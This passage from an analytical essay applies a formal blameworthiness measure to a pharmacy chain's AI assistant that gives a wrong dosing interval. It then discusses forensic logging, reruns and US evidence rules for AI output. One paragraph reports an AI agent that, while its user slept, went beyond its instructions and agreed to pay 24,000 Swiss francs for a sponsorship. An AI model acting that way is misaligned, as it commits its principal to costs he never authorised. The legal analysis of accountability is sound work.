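*P*<sub>act</sub> is the probability of the bad outcome given what the person did, and *P*<sub>alternative</sub> is its probability under the alternative. If the alternative would have made the outcome more likely, the difference counts as zero. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost, or zero if it would have cost less. If there are several alternatives, the highest score among them is used.

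*N* determines how much the cost of an alternative reduces blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice changed Tom's chance of dying from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. If *N* is only slightly larger than the cost of Bob's life, the second factor is close to 0, and so is his score. If *N* is enormous, the factor is close to 1 and the cost barely lowers his score. *N* has to be larger than the cost of any available alternative, but how much larger is a judgment about the situation.

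Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes use the probabilities that a person ought to have had instead of the ones the person actually believed. They would do this for a drunk driver who sincerely thinks an accident is unlikely, or a doctor who thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. The pharmacy chain therefore can't lower its score by never testing the assistant.

For the pharmacy, the alternative is the second check, which costs $20,000 a year and catches 80% of wrong intervals. Suppose that *N* is $100,000, so the cost factor is 0.8. For a single conversation with the abbreviation, the check reduces the chance of harm from 3% to 0.6%, and the score is

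(0.03 − 0.006) × 0.8 ≈ 0.02

But 100 customers a year use the abbreviation. The chance that at least one of them is harmed is 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or 95.2%, without the check and 1 − 0.994<sup>100</sup>, or 45.2%, with it. The score for that outcome is

(0.952 − 0.452) × 0.8 ≈ 0.40

The chain's omission is the same in both calculations, but its score is about twenty times higher when we describe the outcome more broadly. An even broader description can reduce the score to almost zero. The table assumes that the check works equally well on all 100 of the chain's harmful errors.

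| Outcome | Chance without the check | Chance with the check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant harms this customer in one conversation | 3% | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| This abbreviation leads to harm at least once in a year | 95.2% | 45.2% | 0.40 |
| Any wrong interval leads to harm at least once in a year | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |
| Wrong intervals harm more than 50 customers in a year | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 0.80 |

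In the third row, the chain expects 100 injuries without the check and 20 with it. Someone is practically certain to be hurt either way, so the formula assigns the chain almost no blame for omitting a check that would prevent an expected 80 injuries.

Courts already argue about how broadly to describe a harm. The formula doesn't settle that argument, but it does show how much the description can affect blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider it natural to assign blame for a particular outcome, since a prosecutor also has to decide which outcomes to charge somebody with. The relevant outcome is the customer's injury in the customer's own claim, and the number of injuries in a year when a regulator is deciding on a fine. Neither the customer nor the regulator should use "at least one injury", because that description treats one injury and a hundred as the same.

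A score of 0.02 is low mainly because the harm was unlikely in any one conversation, so it doesn't mean that the chain is 2% to blame for the injury. Scores are more useful for comparing precautions against the same outcome. For example, a check that cost $20,000 and caught only 40% of errors would score half as much for the single conversation, so leaving it out would be less blameworthy.

### Objections to the measure

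The choice of *N* is partly arbitrary. Lowering it from $100,000 to $25,000 reduces the first two scores in the table to about 0.005 and 0.10. An *N* of $100,000 is allowed only if every alternative costs less than that. If having pharmacists read every answer for $50 million counts as an alternative, *N* has to exceed $50 million, and the check's $20,000 cost is then almost no excuse. That $20,000 also covers a whole year, and spreading it over 10 million conversations would raise the first score to 0.024.

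The probabilities are uncertain too, because the 3% comes from reruns after the accident. If a careful chain would have estimated the risk at 0.5% before launch, the first two scores would be about 0.003 and 0.24.

More seriously, the formula has no separate term for how bad the outcome is. Leaving out the check gets the same score whether the wrong interval causes a mild rash or kidney failure, unless somebody chooses a larger *N* for the graver harm. The Hand formula handles this better because it multiplies the probability of harm by the size of the loss.

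Groups cause another problem, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish. His own restraint would make almost no difference, so his blameworthiness score is close to zero, even though the fishermen together destroy the fishery.

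Friedenberg and Halpern therefore score the group first, by comparing what happened with what its members could have achieved together and at what cost. If the fishermen share no language and can't coordinate, the group's score is low. Otherwise it may be high. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the score among the members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the group's score when they join, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

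The pharmacy chain and its supplier can be in the same position as the fishermen. Suppose the 3% failure rate remains unless the chain replaces an outdated leaflet and the supplier makes the model ask about ambiguous abbreviations. Neither can reduce the risk alone, so each scores zero. If making both repairs would eliminate the error at negligible cost, the group scores 0.03. The first company to join adds nothing and the second adds 0.03, so each gets 0.015 when averaged over both orders. This is fairer than zero, but the court would still have to decide whose beliefs to use, a question Friedenberg and Halpern leave open.

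Beckers (2023) objects in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* that the original condition can leave nobody responsible even for a deliberate killing. Two assassins shoot at the same victim, each certain that the other will shoot too. Neither changes the probability of death, so neither meets the condition. Beckers keeps the rule that people should make the bad outcome as unlikely as they can, but adds that when two acts leave it equally likely, people should choose the one less likely to *cause* it. An assassin who could have held fire therefore breaks this rule.

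Beckers also requires that the act actually caused the outcome. The formula for blameworthiness does not include this, so the chain gets the same score for skipping the check whether or not the check would have caught this customer's error. A court deciding on compensation has to establish causation separately. Beckers treats responsibility as a weaker notion than blame and a precondition for it, so he doesn't offer his definition as a full account of blame either.

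### What somebody has to save

All of these tests require the right records. For the pharmacy assistant, the records include the customer's message and the answer, the exact version of the model, its instructions, the leaflet it had loaded, the temperature setting, and the random seed or draws. If each conversation takes 10 kilobytes, a year of them fills about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The chain has to store the instructions and leaflets only once per version.

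Reproducing an incident takes more evidence when the system is an agent that acts on files and websites. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full transcript and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, so the paper suggests having a language model imitate the services' replies.

Yao discusses a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. The log can show where the agent went beyond its instructions, which is why Yao wants courts to treat such logs as the main evidence. But to find out how often the agent would make such a deal, an expert would have to rerun the negotiation with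 a simulated businessman, because the real one's replies can be reused only until the agent writes something different. The measured failure rate then depends partly on how pushy the simulated businessman is, so the expert should try several versions.

A saved version number is useless if nobody can run the model. The supplier has to keep the model's parameters and the software that runs them, and ideally access to the same kind of processors. It doesn't have to keep selling the model. Yao would make forensic logging part of what the law expects of a reasonable developer of an agent. That seems right where an error can injure someone, because otherwise a developer that records nothing makes itself harder to sue.

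Privacy is the main argument against keeping everything. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). The order came in a copyright case over the use of *New York Times* articles to train OpenAI's models, and it covered even the private chats of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. OpenAI objected, but a second judge upheld the order in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in* (2025). He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used the model to infringe copyright. The general duty to preserve logs ended in October 2025, but Willison (2025) notes that logs already saved remained accessible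 and that OpenAI had to keep data on accounts the newspaper had flagged.

The orders show that a court can stop a company from deleting evidence, but only after somebody has sued. A customer who falls ill may take months to connect the illness with the assistant's answer. American litigants generally have to preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge can penalise them if they don't. But the chain has no reason to expect a lawsuit from an ordinary conversation. A fixed retention period would work better, with the records encrypted and available only after a complaint or a court order.

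### Access for the other side

The customer's expert also needs access to the old model, with its original settings and the ability to choose the seed. A public chatbot rarely offers this. If only the supplier's engineers can run the tests, they can try several temperatures or seeds and report the most favourable result. The customer's expert could do the same with different prompt wordings.

A sensible solution is for both sides to agree on a test plan in advance and have a neutral expert run it on the supplier's computers. The plan would fix the number of runs, the definition of a wrong answer and the edits to try, and the expert would report every result. The supplier would not have to hand over the model, which would protect its trade secrets.

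### How courts screen expert evidence

In American federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether a method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and its error rate.

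Fresh-seed reruns should do well under this rule, because anyone with access can repeat them and the margin of error is easy to calculate. They are most likely to fail the last requirement. An expert who reran a newer version of the assistant, or set the temperature to zero, has applied a good method to the wrong system. Explanations based on a model's internal activity are easier to challenge, because the tools behind them have so far done little to help predict which edits will change an answer.

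An expert who uses AI to do the testing, for example to label the 200 answers as right or wrong, also has to show that the AI is reliable.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert witness in a New York court had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of damages but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge put a similar investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three answers between about $948,000 and $951,000. This showed that Copilot's answers vary, but not which of them, if any, was correct. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it.

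The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Legal Theory Blog's summary of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, includes his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No American rule directly prevents this. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has proposed a Rule 707 that would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert. The latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the output.

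The draft's accompanying note would have judges consider many of the questions that matter for reruns, including what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, whether anyone has tested it in similar circumstances, and whether the other side has access to it.

The rule may never take effect. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it and to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest possible effective date more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

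Even if it does, it probably wouldn't stop the pharmacy's customer from testifying that she typed the same message again at home and got another wrong answer. She would be describing what the assistant does, not relying on its answer as an expert opinion. But if she asked the assistant why it had made the mistake and offered its reply as the explanation, the draft rule would probably apply, and she would ordinarily need an expert to show that the explanation was reliable.
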